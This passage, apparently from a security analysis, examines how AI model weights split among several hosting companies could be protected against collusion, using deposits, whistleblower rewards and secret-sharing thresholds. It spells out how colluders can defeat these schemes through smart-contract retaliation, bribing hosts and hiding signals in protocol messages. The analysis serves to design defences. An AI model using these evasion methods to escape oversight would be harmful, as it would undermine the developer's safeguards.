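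The developer could instead stop paying rewards once it learns of an outside leak. Colluders might then try to stage a leak, for example by publishing the weights anonymously. But that would destroy most of what they had gained, so this rule may be safer than it first appears.

### Evidence from cartels that confess

Antitrust leniency programmes offer the best evidence on whether companies will betray their partners. The United States introduced one in 1978, but it attracted only about one application a year. In 1993, the government made immunity automatic for the first company to report a cartel before an investigation began, and applications rose to more than one a month.

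Hidden cartels can't be counted, so a rise in confessions doesn't necessarily mean there are fewer cartels. Nathan Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, compared how many cartels the authorities discovered before and after the 1993 reform. Discoveries rose at first and then fell below their pre-reform level, as expected if leniency exposes existing cartels and discourages new ones. Miller estimated that the chance of detection rose by about 60% and that the rate of cartel formation fell by a similar proportion.

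The European evidence is weaker. Steffen Brenner's *An Empirical Study of the European Corporate Leniency Program* (2009) found that the programme the European Commission adopted in 1996 shortened investigations by about a year and a half, but found no clear evidence that the programme made cartels less stable.

Leniency normally cancels a fine but pays no reward, so a company has a reason to confess only if it fears that it will be caught or that a partner will confess first. Hosts that leave no trace and expect one another to stay silent have little to fear, so immunity alone might never get a first confession. A reward gives them a reason to confess even without that fear. *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (Maria Bigoni, Sven-Olof Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2012) compared the two approaches in a laboratory experiment. Leniency reduced the number of cartels, but those that still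 formed were more stable. When the experimenters paid rewards, participants reported cartels systematically and prices fell. The amounts at stake were tiny compared with the value of a leading model, and the participants had no business relationships to protect.

The German truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by reporting its price-fixing cartel with other European manufacturers. In 2016, the European Commission fined four of the others a total of €2.9 billion. But MAN came forward in 2010, more than 13 years after the cartel began. Andreas Gärtner and Jun Zhou found in *Delays in Leniency Application* (2012) that companies in European cases often applied for leniency long after their cartel had collapsed.

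After such a delay, a report of weight theft would be almost useless to the developer, because the model would be obsolete. The report would still hurt the other hosts if their deposits were still in place, but few developers could keep a billion dollars of each host's money locked up for 13 years. A contract should therefore reward early reports more than late ones.

Price-fixers can't ask a court to enforce a promise not to confess, because their agreement is illegal. Hosts could write that promise into a smart contract, which needs no court, so they may betray each other less readily than price-fixers have.

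## How colluders can use contracts to prevent betrayal

In Dong and colleagues' scheme, the traitor escapes punishment because its partner's contract checks only the answers. Colluders who know the developer pays for reports can write a contract that checks for reports instead. Kelkar and colleagues call this smart collusion. The colluders have the same tools as the developer, and they move last because the developer has to publish its scheme before they write their contract.

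The game runs as follows.

1. The developer announces its rewards and fines and collects a deposit from each host.
2. The hosts agree on a retaliation contract and put deposits into it. The contract can fine its members after a report and can also move money between them.
3. Each host decides whether to pool its share. If all of them do, each gains V.
4. Every host that can prove the theft decides whether to report it, and both contracts then pay out.

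The basic one-whistle mechanism does almost nothing to stop such contracts. In the running example, each host deposits $1.001 billion with the developer, but a sole reporter ends up only $1 million better off than if it had stayed quiet. Suppose each host also puts slightly more than $1 million into a contract that destroys all the money it holds if anyone reports. No host then gains by reporting, so three hosts could protect a $3 billion theft with slightly more than $3 million in total.

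A smart contract acts only when someone sends it a message, and a host has no reason to send one that would burn its own deposit. Colluders can solve this problem by offering a small reward to anyone who messages the contract when a host reports the collusion.

### Why no reward scheme is completely safe

Kelkar and colleagues prove that colluders can defeat any scheme of this type with a large enough retaliation deposit. Let D be the deposit that each of n hosts leaves with the developer, and suppose all rewards come out of these deposits. The colluders' contract takes (n − 1)D from each host, returns the money if nobody reports, and destroys all of it if anybody does. The proof covers the case where one host reports and the others stay silent.

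1. The developer's scheme fines each host some amount S, which can't exceed D.
2. The fines have to cover the rewards, so the reporter receives at most nS.
3. The reporter also pays the fine, so it gains at most (n − 1)S, which is no more than (n − 1)D.
4. It then loses (n − 1)D under the colluders' contract, so reporting leaves it no better off.

Each host therefore does best to stay silent if the others do. All of them keep V, which is more than they would get from honest hosting, so pooling followed by silence is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. With three hosts and a D of $1.001 billion, a retaliation deposit of about $2 billion each is always enough.

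Anonymous reports don't change the result, because the contract punishes every colluder if anyone reports, no matter who it was. Proof that identifies every colluder doesn't help the developer either. When all three shares are needed, the developer already knows that all three hosts took part, and the theorem still holds. If the developer adds its own money to the reward, the colluders need a deposit larger by the same amount, but in theory a large enough deposit can offset any finite reward.

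The theorem places no limit on what colluders can lock up. Gong points out that deterrence is possible when retaliation is limited, and that colluders who rely on a contract are easier to stop than colluders who trust each other completely. The schemes that work against such contracts also protect secrets that stay valuable when several parties know them, such as weights used for internal research.

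### Paying the whistleblower everything

In Kelkar and colleagues' strengthened scheme, each host deposits V + γ, plus a tiny amount to break ties, where γ is a safety margin that the developer chooses. A sole reporter takes nearly all the deposits. If two or more hosts report, every host loses its deposit and nobody gets a reward. A retaliation contract with deposits of (n − 1)γ or less cannot defeat this scheme.

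When there are three hosts, V is $1 billion and γ is $0.1 billion, each host deposits about $1.1 billion. The table doesn't include the colluders' own contract.

| After all three hosts have pooled their shares | Reporter's total gain | Each other host's total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reports | – | $1 billion |
| One host reports | $3.2 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| Two or more report | −$0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |

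Suppose the colluders put $0.2 billion each into a retaliation contract. Silence isn't stable, because a host gains $2.2 billion by reporting and forfeits only its $0.2 billion deposit. Once a host reports, the other two are each slightly more than $0.1 billion worse off than if they had stayed honest. Compensating them would take slightly more than $0.2 billion in total, so the reporter would rather forfeit its deposit. At least one host therefore expects to lose money and refuses to pool its share.

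No scheme with the same deposit can do better if only one host, A, can prove the theft, because the colluders can write a contract that makes A pay γ to each of the others after any report. If A would earn less than (n − 1)γ by reporting, it stays silent and everyone keeps V. If it would earn more, it reports and pays. Each of the others then has gained V, lost at most V + γ and received γ, so none of them does worse than an honest host.

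Kelkar and colleagues show that, when several hosts can prove the theft, their scheme is the best of those in which some stable pattern of reporting leaves the colluders with a joint profit. Whether a scheme outside this group could do better is an open problem.

Colluders don't always need to stay silent, as the case in which A reports and pays shows. They can agree in advance that A will report, collect $3.3 billion and compensate the others. A retaliation deposit just above $0.2 billion is enough to make A pay B and C their $0.1 billion each, but they only break even, and A keeps nearly the whole $3 billion. Enforcing an equal split would take a deposit of about $2.2 billion.

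A planned report would work badly for stolen weights, because it would tell the developer about the theft. B and C could then be dismissed and together lose hosting contracts worth $3.6 billion, which is more than the theft brings in. Colluders would have to rely on silence, which requires a retaliation deposit of about $2.2 billion each instead of $0.2 billion. Kelkar and colleagues' model leaves out losses from dismissal.

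This extra protection depends on the developer not punishing the host that reports. A reporter that also lost its $1.8 billion contract would gain only $0.4 billion, so a retaliation deposit of that size would deter it from reporting. The developer can promise to keep the reporter as a host, provided it knows which host reported, but only the government can promise not to prosecute.

The scheme is weaker when fewer shares are needed to rebuild the model. If t shares are enough, it withstands retaliation deposits of only up to (t − 1)γ, which is $0.1 billion when any two of the three hosts can rebuild the model. The reward also needs a limit, because if A and B pooled their shares and the reporter took all three deposits, they could split the $1.1 billion that C had deposited with the developer. In a related example, Kelkar and colleagues limit the reward to about t deposits, which removes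 this profit but doesn't return C's money.

Colluders might also program a jointly owned account to report the theft automatically. Against the basic one-whistle mechanism, this requires no retaliation deposit. If nobody else has reported, the account collects the reward of about $1 billion and divides it equally among the hosts. Each host gains $1 billion from the weights, loses about $1 billion to the developer and receives about a third of a billion from the account, so the theft is still profitable. To prevent this, the developer must raise each deposit from V + γ to nV/(n − 1) + γ, which is $1.6 billion in the example. It could instead pay only accounts that a single named host controls.

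### Why three hosts are the hardest case

At the example's interest rate of 11.1%, a $1.1 billion deposit costs a host about $122 million a year, of which the safety margin γ accounts for $11 million. The margin costs little because it gives little protection. A large cloud company could probably lock up $10 billion. To withstand that, γ would have to be $5 billion, which would raise each host's deposit to $6 billion. That deposit would cost the host $667 million a year, compared with the $200 million a year it earns from the contract.

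In Kelkar and colleagues' example with 1,000 parties, an extra $1,000 from each protects against retaliation deposits of roughly $1 million, because each extra dollar is multiplied by 999. With three hosts, the multiplier is only 2, so the same $1,000 from each would protect against deposits of roughly $2,000.

The next table shows what the developer must collect to withstand retaliation deposits of $1 billion each, with the total prize still at $3 billion. It assumes that rebuilding the model requires every share.

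| Hosts | V for each host | Deposit each host leaves with the developer | Retaliation deposit as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | 0.67 |
| 10 | $300 million | $411 million | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | $3 million | $4 million | 250 |

The developer's deposits total between $4 billion and $4.5 billion in every row, so a larger group saves the developer little money, but it makes the theft harder for colluders to fund. A member of the large committee that had deposited $4 million would have to raise another $1 billion to take part. Each of three hosts would have to raise less than it had already deposited with the developer, and companies able to make the first deposit could probably make the second.

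Borrowing wouldn't help the small members much. Kelkar and colleagues argue that a lender would risk losing the deposit and would be unwilling to lend without full collateral.

Three hosts can also use fewer deposits, because only a colluder that can prove the theft has to put money at risk. If A alone assembled the weights and ran the stolen model for all three, B and C couldn't prove they knew the weights, so only A would need a retaliation deposit. This works only if the developer's scheme doesn't accept ordinary evidence, such as messages, as proof.

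### Buyers who come and go

The impossibility theorem does not apply to one setting, in which a group of servers runs a public service for years, such as signing documents, and must record every request. A client may offer extra money for an unrecorded signature. The client can later prove that it received one, so the servers need a deposit from the client to deter it from doing so.

The servers can leave their own deposits with the scheme's operator indefinitely, as a cost of doing business, but the client wants one signature and then its money back. Once the servers return the client's deposit, the client can report them anonymously and collect the reward. To prevent this, the servers would have to hold the deposit forever, and few clients would accept that for a single signature. Kelkar and colleagues conclude that the basic one-whistle deposit is then enough, whatever retaliation contract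 the servers write.

A buyer of stolen weights resembles this client in some ways. It is an outsider, has no deposit with the developer, and can prove that it has the weights. It might even want to report the hosts after it finishes using the model.

But the hosts don't need to hold the buyer's deposit forever, because weights go out of date. Suppose the developer offers $1 billion for a report, and the hosts demand to hold a $1 billion deposit from the buyer for two years. The wait costs the buyer $190 million at a δ of 0.9, which is small compared with a prize of $3 billion. By the end of it, the developer may have reduced each host's deposit to about $62.5 million, in line with the falling value of the weights, and would have little left to pay as a reward.

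The buyer also has more to lose by reporting than someone who bought a signature, because it would admit to receiving stolen property and might lose the use of the model. A state that bought the weights to use itself would have little interest in a reward. The result for passing clients therefore helps a developer somewhat against small buyers who want quick money, but not against the buyers who would pay most.

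### Setting deposits when nobody knows V

The safety margin has to cover both retaliation and errors in the estimate of V. If each of three hosts deposits D, the strengthened scheme withstands a retaliation deposit of at most 2(D − V). If D is $1.1 billion, this limit is $0.2 billion when V is $1 billion, $0.1 billion when V is $1.05 billion, and zero when V is $1.1 billion.

Some secrets have an obvious value. If a committee holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet worth W and any t members can steal the money, each thief gains W/t. When a secret's value is private, Kelkar and colleagues suggest treating the deposits as insurance. The customer names the loss it wants to cover, the committee raises its deposits to match, and the customer receives that amount if somebody proves a theft. Charging a premium discourages customers from overstating the loss.

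Compensating the customer requires larger deposits, because the scheme also has to pay the reporter. Each member must then deposit 2tV/n + γ, which is $2.1 billion per host when there are three hosts and all three shares are needed.

Insurance suits model weights poorly because a developer may lose far more or far less from a theft than the hosts gain, whereas a customer whose wallet is emptied loses the same amount the thieves gain. If the developer insured its own loss, the deposits could still be too small to deter hosts that wanted the weights for research.

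The developer also knows the secret, whereas the wallet's owner never learns the key. The developer could therefore stage a false report through a friendly host and claim the insurance. Kelkar and colleagues leave this case to future work. The developer could still pay a kind of premium by covering the hosts' cost of capital. At 11.1%, naming a V of $2 billion instead of $1 billion would cost it an extra $111 million a year for each host, so it would have a reason not to exaggerate V.

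V can also change after the hosts sign. If the contents of a wallet grow, the committee can add to its deposits, or the customer can accept weaker protection. Lin and colleagues' theorem implies that a fixed deposit must cover the highest remaining value over time. Suppose a model would earn thieves $0.2 billion in its first year and $1.5 billion in each of the next two, because the tools that make it useful arrive late. Its remaining value is $2.77 billion at the start and $2.85 billion a year later, so a deposit that covers only the starting value would be too small by then.

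Gradual changes like this are manageable, but Kelkar and colleagues suspect that no good scheme exists when V can jump. A model's value could jump if somebody discovered that it could automate a valuable kind of research, and the hosts might learn this before the developer.

### Could large companies make such a contract?

No court would enforce the colluders' agreement, just as none would enforce a price-fixing agreement. A separate promise of secrecy would also fail, because the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit ruled in *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun Well Surveying Company* (1972) that a nondisclosure agreement doesn't bind anyone to keep quiet about criminal activity.

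*Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts* (Schrepel, 2019) lists the features that make smart contracts attractive to companies with illegal agreements: no central operator can stop the code, the parties appear only under pseudonyms, and nobody can easily alter the record. The law firm Perkins Coie warns that a cartel could program automatic punishment for cheating, so members would not have to decide whether to carry it out. An article in the Network Law Review adds that such programs could make side payments between colluders, which a planned report would require.

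These features suit anonymous traders better than public companies. A cloud company would have to move about $2.2 billion into cryptocurrency, lock it in a program with no stated business purpose, and explain this to its finance staff and auditors. The public ledger would show three large deposits arriving together, and investigators who later linked the addresses to the companies would have a permanent record of the agreement.

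The retaliation contract must also be able to detect a report. Kelkar and colleagues assume that the developer's scheme is public. If the developer instead used an ordinary contract and a confidential arbitrator, the retaliation contract could not observe the outcome directly. The punished hosts would know they had lost their deposits, but someone all the colluders trusted would have to confirm the loss to the retaliation contract.

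Retaliation can itself be a crime. The U.S. Code's *Retaliating against a witness, victim, or an informant* sets a prison term of up to ten years for deliberately harming someone, including their livelihood, for giving law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence. Conspiring to do so carries the same penalty. An agreement to destroy a host's deposit if it went to the authorities would probably fall under this rule. The rule would not cover retaliation for a report made only to the developer's reward scheme, so the developer should require reporters to inform the authorities as well.

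Large companies have less conspicuous ways to punish each other. Each host could prepay another for $2 billion of computing capacity under an ordinary-looking contract. If one host reported the theft, the host it had prepaid could refuse to deliver. The host that reported could sue, but courts often refuse to help either party to an illegal bargain, and its report would have revealed what the prepayment was for. The hosts could also cancel joint projects or reveal each other's past misconduct.

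Anonymous reporting is more useful against this kind of punishment than against a contract that burns every deposit. If B reports, A knows only that it was B or C, and punishing both would hurt a partner that kept its word. But B would struggle to stay anonymous if the developer spared only B's hosting contract, or if a $2.2 billion gain appeared in B's accounts.

*Collusion, blackmail and whistle-blowing*, an economic analysis of supervisors who collude with the people they oversee, likewise explicitly models the penalty for walking away from a collusive agreement. If hosts expect to steal a new model every year, one that walks away also loses later thefts worth $9 billion to it. This loss requires no contract and no way to identify who reported. Under the strengthened scheme, a sole reporter gains the other two hosts' deposits, so each deposit would have to exceed $4.5 billion to make betrayal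 worthwhile. Deposits that large would cost each host about $500 million a year, two and a half times what it earns from hosting.

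## Hosts that are malicious, honest or self-interested

Fines, deposits and rewards work only on a host that minds losing money. A host that ignores penalties also changes the other hosts' incentives, because it can give its share away.

Suppose three hosts could pool their shares to steal a model worth $3 billion, split equally, and each would lose $4 billion if the collusion were discovered. If the probability of discovery is 0.3, each host's expected loss is $1.2 billion. This exceeds its $1 billion gain, so nobody steals. Suppose instead that an intruder controls host C and will give its share to anyone who asks. In a 3-of-3 scheme, where rebuilding the model takes all three shares, A and B can split the $3 billion between themselves. Each gains $1.5 billion, which exceeds the expected loss, so the theft is profitable. In a 2-of-3 scheme, A needs only C's share and can take the whole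 $3 billion.

Lin and colleagues require a coalition's deposits to total at least what the coalition gains. A malicious host's deposit doesn't count, because the risk of losing it wouldn't change what the host does, so the self-interested hosts have to deposit more.

| Malicious hosts | Deposit per self-interested host, 3-of-3 | Deposit per self-interested host, 2-of-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |
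| 1 | $1.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2 | $3 billion | No deposit is enough |

C could also publish its share. In a 2-of-3 scheme, A could then rebuild the model without speaking to anyone. A would have no accomplice to report it, so a whistleblowing mechanism would have nobody to reward.

### The Byzantine-altruistic-rational model

*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) proposed a model for computer systems whose machines belong to many owners. A rational party deviates from the protocol only when it gains by doing so. An altruistic party follows the protocol even when it would gain by deviating. A Byzantine party may do anything. Byzantine parties include broken and hacked machines, as well as parties with goals the designer doesn't know about, such as harming the system.

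Aiyer and colleagues criticized both of the simpler models. A system designed to treat every deviation as a fault works only while faults are few, which is unrealistic when everyone can gain by cheating. If the designer instead assumes that everyone is selfish, one broken machine may be enough to disrupt the system.

They tested the model by building BAR-B, a service whose users back up files on each other's machines. A file's owner compresses and encrypts it, splits it into redundant chunks and sends these to other users, who return signed receipts. If a user later fails to produce a chunk, the receipt and the user's signed reply prove the breach, and the others expel that user. The prototype backed up 100 megabytes to ten machines in under four minutes, and the owner could still recover the data if three of the machines failed.

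BAR-B's guarantees cover rational and altruistic users, who can retrieve their data for as long as the storage lease lasts, normally 30 days. Nobody can produce proof of misbehaviour against a user who followed the rules, and a user whose disk fails gets time to rejoin and recover its files. Nobody can exceed their storage quota without risking being caught. These guarantees hold if at most (n − 2)/3 of the n users are Byzantine and taking part is worthwhile for the rest. The service doesn't need any altruists, but it needs at least five users to tolerate one Byzantine member.

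The model is much less helpful against collusion. Aiyer and colleagues assume that rational users don't collude, classify any who do as Byzantine, and leave a less restrictive assumption to future work. Three self-interested hosts that pooled their shares would therefore count as three Byzantine parties, and the model's guarantees would no longer hold.

In BAR-B, owners encrypt their files before sending them, so secrecy doesn't depend on the users who store them. A developer can't protect its weights this way, because the hosts have to compute with their shares. BAR-B's proofs of misbehaviour also can't be used against a host that secretly copies its share, because they require two contradictory messages signed by the same party, and copying produces no signed messages.

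### Robustness against coalitions and malicious parties

*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) defined a standard that covers collusion and malice together. The paper uses t for the number of malicious parties, so m now stands for the number of shares needed to rebuild the weights.

A plan is *k-resilient* if no member of any coalition of up to k parties can gain when the coalition deviates. It is *t-immune* if no group of up to t parties can make anyone else worse off, whatever the group does. A (k,t)-robust plan has both properties, and its resilience holds even when the t malicious parties help the coalition. In symbols, take any coalition C of up to k parties and any separate group T of up to t malicious ones. For every member i of C,

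uᵢ(C follows the plan, T does anything) ≥ uᵢ(C deviates, T does the same thing),

where uᵢ is i's payoff and everyone else follows the plan. A Nash equilibrium is the special case with k = 1 and t = 0.

This version of resilience is strict, because a deviation that benefits only one member violates it. Abraham and colleagues chose it because a member with a lot to gain could pay or threaten the others. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (2021) calls this strong resilience and also defines a weaker version, under which a deviation counts only if every member gains. Suppose only host A can use a stolen model, and it pays the others nothing for their shares. Pooling the shares then benefits only A, so honest hosting satisfies the weaker version but not the strict one. Hosts can pay each other, so a developer should use the strict version.

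Immunity protects only the players in the game. If the three hosts are the only players, a malicious group could publish the weights without harming another host, so the developer has to count as a player. Reward schemes that fine an innocent third host along with the colluders also violate immunity.

For secret sharing, the basic requirement is

k + t < m,

because the malicious parties might hand their shares to the coalition. A 3-of-3 scheme therefore withstands two self-interested colluders, or one who has the help of one malicious host. A 2-of-3 scheme withstands only a single host of either kind. Within these limits, the colluders hold too few shares to learn anything and the developer needs no penalties. Beyond them, it depends on incentives.

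Abraham and colleagues also asked when parties can do without a trusted mediator, who would collect everyone's information and tell each party only what it should know. For hosting, the mediator would be a trusted machine that held the whole model and answered queries. In *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007) completed the list of conditions for replacing the mediator and proved that no method works in general with fewer parties than those conditions require.

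| Number of parties n | What the parties need | Fewest parties for k = 1 and t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3k + 3t | Private messages only | 7 |
| More than 2k + 3t | Known payoffs and a way to punish deviation | 6 |
| More than 2k + 2t | A way to broadcast to everyone | 5 |
| More than k + 3t | Cryptography | 5 |
| More than k + t | Cryptography and a trusted directory of public keys | 3 |

In the last three rows, a party might still gain a tiny amount by deviating.

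Three cloud companies could easily set up a directory of keys, so the last row applies to them. They can replace the trusted mediator even if one of them is malicious and another is selfish. But these results assume that the plan was robust with the mediator present. Hosts that together hold m shares could pool them even if a mediator did all the computing, so having enough hosts doesn't prevent the theft.

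### Why blockchains can tolerate larger coalitions

Recent blockchain protocols withstand coalitions of more than half the participants. *SNARE* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh, 2026) studies networks of 5f + 1 computers that vote on which transactions to record, where a decision needs 4f + 1 votes. Standard protocols for such networks are safe against coalitions of about 20% of the computers. *SNARE* adds a round of voting after the provisional decision. Two conflicting decisions would then need 8f + 2 votes in total, so at least 3f + 1 computers would have to vote for both, or 61 in a network of 101. A smaller coalition can't make the network record two conflicting decisions, whatever its motives, and the protocol requires no deposits.

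The extra round works because a false decision has to reach the honest computers, which can compare the votes. Hosts that copy their shares send nothing to the honest hosts, so an extra round of messages would not stop them. The closest equivalent for model weights is a high threshold m, which also works regardless of the hosts' motives.

*STAKE* (Naderi and Gramoli, 2026) requires only slightly more than a third of the participants to be honest. The others may be malicious or self-interested, as long as the malicious ones make up less than a third. Anyone who betrays an attempt to spend the same money twice receives a reward from the attackers' forfeited deposits. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, a deposit of 1% of the money a participant can transfer is enough, even when the attackers spend their gains on bribes.

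Such small deposits wouldn't protect weights. Attackers on a blockchain rarely succeed because they have to cut parts of the network off from each other, and they leave contradictory signed messages as evidence. Hosts can pool their shares without splitting a network or leaving such evidence.

Paying traitors with the attackers' money is still useful. Under the strengthened whistleblowing scheme of Kelkar and colleagues, a sole reporter receives nearly all the deposits, including that of a malicious host. In a 3-of-3 scheme, a malicious host C needs both A and B, and either could join, report the theft and collect C's $1.1 billion deposit. A state behind C could respond by promising A and B more than the $2.2 billion that each would gain by reporting instead of staying silent. That would cost the state at least $4.4 billion, which may be less than the model is worth to it.

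### Groups with no honest members, and groups with a few

Lysyanskaya and Triandopoulos, in *Rationality and Adversarial Behavior in Multi-Party Computation* (2006), consider groups with no honest parties, only self-interested and malicious ones. Their protocol lets the parties compute a joint answer, and about half of its rounds contain a fake answer, as in rational secret sharing. In a group of n, it tolerates up to ⌈n/2⌉ − 2 malicious parties, which is none in a group of three or four, one in a group of five and three in a group of ten. The malicious parties can stop the computation but learn nothing beyond what the answer reveals.

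They subtract two because malicious parties that were only one share short could give all their shares to a self-interested party. That party would add its own share, learn the answer and have no reason to continue. The race to report a theft also tolerates at most m − 2 malicious hosts, for much the same reason.

A few honest parties can change how a self-interested majority behaves. In Ong and colleagues' protocol for recovering a secret with a threshold of m shares, m − 1 parties reveal their shares first. The rest reveal theirs only if everyone in the first group did. A self-interested party in the first group reveals its share because the second group probably contains an honest party that will supply the last share needed. If there are 100 parties, the threshold is 50, and each party has a 10% chance of being honest, the chance that none of the 51 parties in the second group is honest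 is 0.9⁵¹, or about 0.5%.

This kind of honesty among hosts that want to pool their shares would help them collude. But when all three shares are needed, the second group is a single host, and the others have to trust that particular host.

The developer can benefit from the same uncertainty. A host considering a theft may not know which of the others would report a proposal. If it needs both of the others to join and each accepts half the time, proposing isn't worthwhile if the risk of a report exceeds 4.3%. If one host in twenty is honest and reports every proposal, the risk is at least 5%, so a self-interested host makes no proposal. Honest hosts that refuse but stay silent don't deter proposals in this way.

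### An attacker who buys hosts

*Rational Protocol Design* (Garay, Katz and colleagues, 2013) replaces the game among the parties with a game between two players. A designer publishes a protocol, and an outside attacker studies it and decides which parties to corrupt. The other parties follow the protocol. The attacker can also represent a coalition of the parties.

The attacker earns γₚ for breaking privacy and γ꜀ for falsifying the result, and pays γ$ for each party it corrupts. If it corrupts N parties, its average payoff is

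γₚ × Pr(privacy broken) + γ꜀ × Pr(result falsified) − γ$ × N.

The designer wants to minimize this payoff. Garay and colleagues prove that a secure protocol exists if breaking privacy is worth less to the attacker than the price of buying half the parties, provided the attacker chooses its targets in advance. But suppose the attacker would profit from breaking privacy even after buying t of the n parties, where t is at least n/2, and would also profit from falsifying the result after buying n − t. Then, for some calculations, no protocol removes every profitable attack.

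A developer faces a similar trade-off between theft and interruption. In an m-of-n scheme, an attacker needs m hosts to steal the weights and n − m + 1 to interrupt the service. These numbers are three and one in a 3-of-3 scheme, and two and two in a 2-of-3 scheme. They add up to n + 1, so a higher threshold makes theft harder and interruption easier.

Let W be the value of the weights to the attacker, and let c₁, c₂ and so on be the prices of the hosts, starting with the cheapest. Buying the weights pays if

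W > c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ.

If every host costs c, the condition becomes W > mc. A self-interested host would accept no less than its expected penalty, pL. The table applies this to the running example, with p = 0.3.

| Loss L per host | Lowest price per host | Price of the weights, 3-of-3 | Price of the weights, 2-of-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.8 billion (hosting contract only) | $0.54 billion | $1.62 billion | $1.08 billion |
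| $4 billion | $1.2 billion | $3.6 billion | $2.4 billion |
| $19 billion (low estimate for a very large company) | $5.7 billion | $17.1 billion | $11.4 billion |

A commercial buyer that values a sole copy at $3 billion would buy the weights under either scheme if the hosts had only their contracts to lose. If each host stood to lose $4 billion, the buyer would still buy them under the 2-of-3 scheme but would give up under the 3-of-3 scheme. If p were 0.01, buying the weights from three hosts that each stood to lose $19 billion would cost only $570 million.

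Hosts may hold out for more than these prices, especially in a 3-of-3 scheme. But an attacker that can break into the hosts' machines doesn't have to pay them. If each intrusion costs $20 million, three shares cost $60 million, however large L is. When all three hosts run the same faulty software, the second and third intrusions may cost very little.

This approach needs only an upper limit on W and a lower limit on each host's price, so the developer doesn't have to predict how hosts would bargain with each other. The earlier estimates of the collusion value help to set the limit on W for a commercial buyer, but not for a state.

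### Which hosts belong to which type

A developer can use the three types to compare candidates, although a company's type is partly a guess.

| Possible host | Closest type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large cloud company | Rational | It has a lot of other business to lose, but may want a competitor's model |
| Small hosting company near bankruptcy | Rational, but hard to deter | It can't lose more than it is worth |
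| Host that a state owns or can command | Byzantine | The state may value the model far above any commercial penalty |
| University or charity | Possibly altruistic | It has less commercial use for the model, but may have weaker security |
| The developer itself | Altruistic in effect | It already has the weights |
| Any host that an intruder controls | Byzantine | The owner's intentions no longer matter |

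Suppose a state values a model at $100 billion for military or intelligence work. Even if discovery were certain and cost the host $19 billion, the state could repay that loss five times over. If the probability of discovery is p = 0.3, the loss would have to exceed $333 billion to deter the state. A developer should treat such a host as Byzantine, even though it is rational, because commercial penalties are too small to affect what it does. Other governments might deter the state with sanctions, but the developer doesn't control those.

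A developer has little reason to expect altruism from commercial hosts, since a company that turned down a billion dollars might have to justify this to its shareholders. Altruistic parties do exist. Abraham and colleagues cite measurements of Gnutella, an early file-sharing network, in which almost 70% of users shared nothing while the top 1% of sharing machines supplied nearly half of the responses. But the users who shared files gave up very little by doing so.

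A host's type can also change after a takeover, a financial crisis or a new law, so a host that is trustworthy when it signs may stop being trustworthy before the model is obsolete.

### How honest hosts affect secrecy

An m-of-n scheme keeps the weights secret as long as fewer than m hosts are corruptible. Suppose each of three hosts is incorruptible with a probability of one half, independently of the others. A 3-of-3 scheme needs only one incorruptible host, so secrecy holds with probability

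1 − (1/2)³ = 0.875.

A 2-of-3 scheme needs at least two incorruptible hosts to guarantee that the weights stay secret. If each host is independently incorruptible with probability 1/2, exactly two are incorruptible with probability 3/8 and all three with probability 1/8, for a total of 0.5. The developer would do just as well by giving the whole model to one host, who has the same 0.5 chance of being incorruptible. These figures are pessimistic in one respect, since they assume that corruptible hosts always collude when there are enough of them to reconstruct the model.

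A higher threshold makes the service less reliable. The next table assumes that each host is working 99% of the time and that outages are independent.

| Scheme | Secrecy if each host is incorruptible with probability 0.5 | Secrecy if the probability is 0.9 | Time the service is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 50% | 97.2% | 99.97% |
| 3-of-4 | 68.8% | 99.6% | 99.94% |
| 3-of-3 | 87.5% | 99.9% | 97.0% |
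| 5-of-5 | 96.9% | 99.999% | 95.1% |

The 3-of-3 service is down for about 11 days a year, compared with less than three hours for the 2-of-3 service. The second figure assumes that any two hosts can run the service without the third. PUMA's multiplication method uses all three hosts, so it would need a fallback for when one is down. An outage doesn't destroy the model, because the developer can split its own copy again. A malicious host could still threaten an outage to demand higher fees.

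A 3-of-4 scheme is a reasonable compromise if each host is likely enough to be good. When that probability is 0.9, the scheme is almost as secret as a 3-of-3 scheme and is down for only about five hours a year. It gives up much more secrecy when the probability is 0.5.

All the secrecy figures assume that each host is corruptible independently of the others, which is probably a poor assumption. A single government may be able to command all three hosts, or they may share a software supplier. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some common cause makes all three corruptible, and that otherwise each has a 37.5% chance of being corruptible. Each host is still corruptible half the time overall, but secrecy under the 3-of-3 scheme falls from 87.5% to 75.8%. Under the 2-of-3 scheme it rises slightly, from 50% to 54.7%, because corruptible hosts now tend to occur together instead of being spread across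 more cases. If the three hosts were always corruptible together or not at all, secrecy would be 50% under both schemes.

Choosing hosts in different countries makes it less likely that one government can command all of them. In a 3-of-3 scheme, however, it also lets any one of those governments shut the service down.

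## Protocols designed to prevent collusion, and the channels they cannot close

Deposits can't deter a malicious host, but it still has to communicate with other hosts to pool anything with them. Some cryptographers have therefore tried to design protocols that give dishonest parties no way to coordinate. Ordinary secure computation protocols aren't designed to do this. Their security proofs treat all the dishonest parties as a single attacker that knows everything they know, so a protocol can be proven secure even if those parties can hide signals to each other in its messages.

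### Signals hidden in ordinary messages

Suppose a protocol requires host A to send host B a random number between 0 and 99. A can choose an even number to signal that it is ready to pool its share, or an odd number to signal that it isn't. If the two hosts agreed beforehand on a secret list of coin tosses, they can swap the two meanings whenever the next toss is heads. Every number is then equally likely, and nobody without the list can detect the signal, however many messages they examine.

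Encrypted messages can hide signals too, because encryption mixes in fresh random numbers. A can encrypt the same message repeatedly until the last binary digit of the result matches the bit it wants to send. This takes two attempts on average, and hiding eight bits in one message takes 256.

Cryptographers call such a path a subliminal channel. Simmons's *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* describes how authentication weakens when hidden bits replace some of those that prove who sent a message. If a message carries r bits of proof and the sender uses l of them for a secret signal, only r − l remain to stop forgers. Using 16 of 64 bits this way raises a forger's chance of guessing correctly from one in 2⁶⁴ to one in 2⁴⁸.

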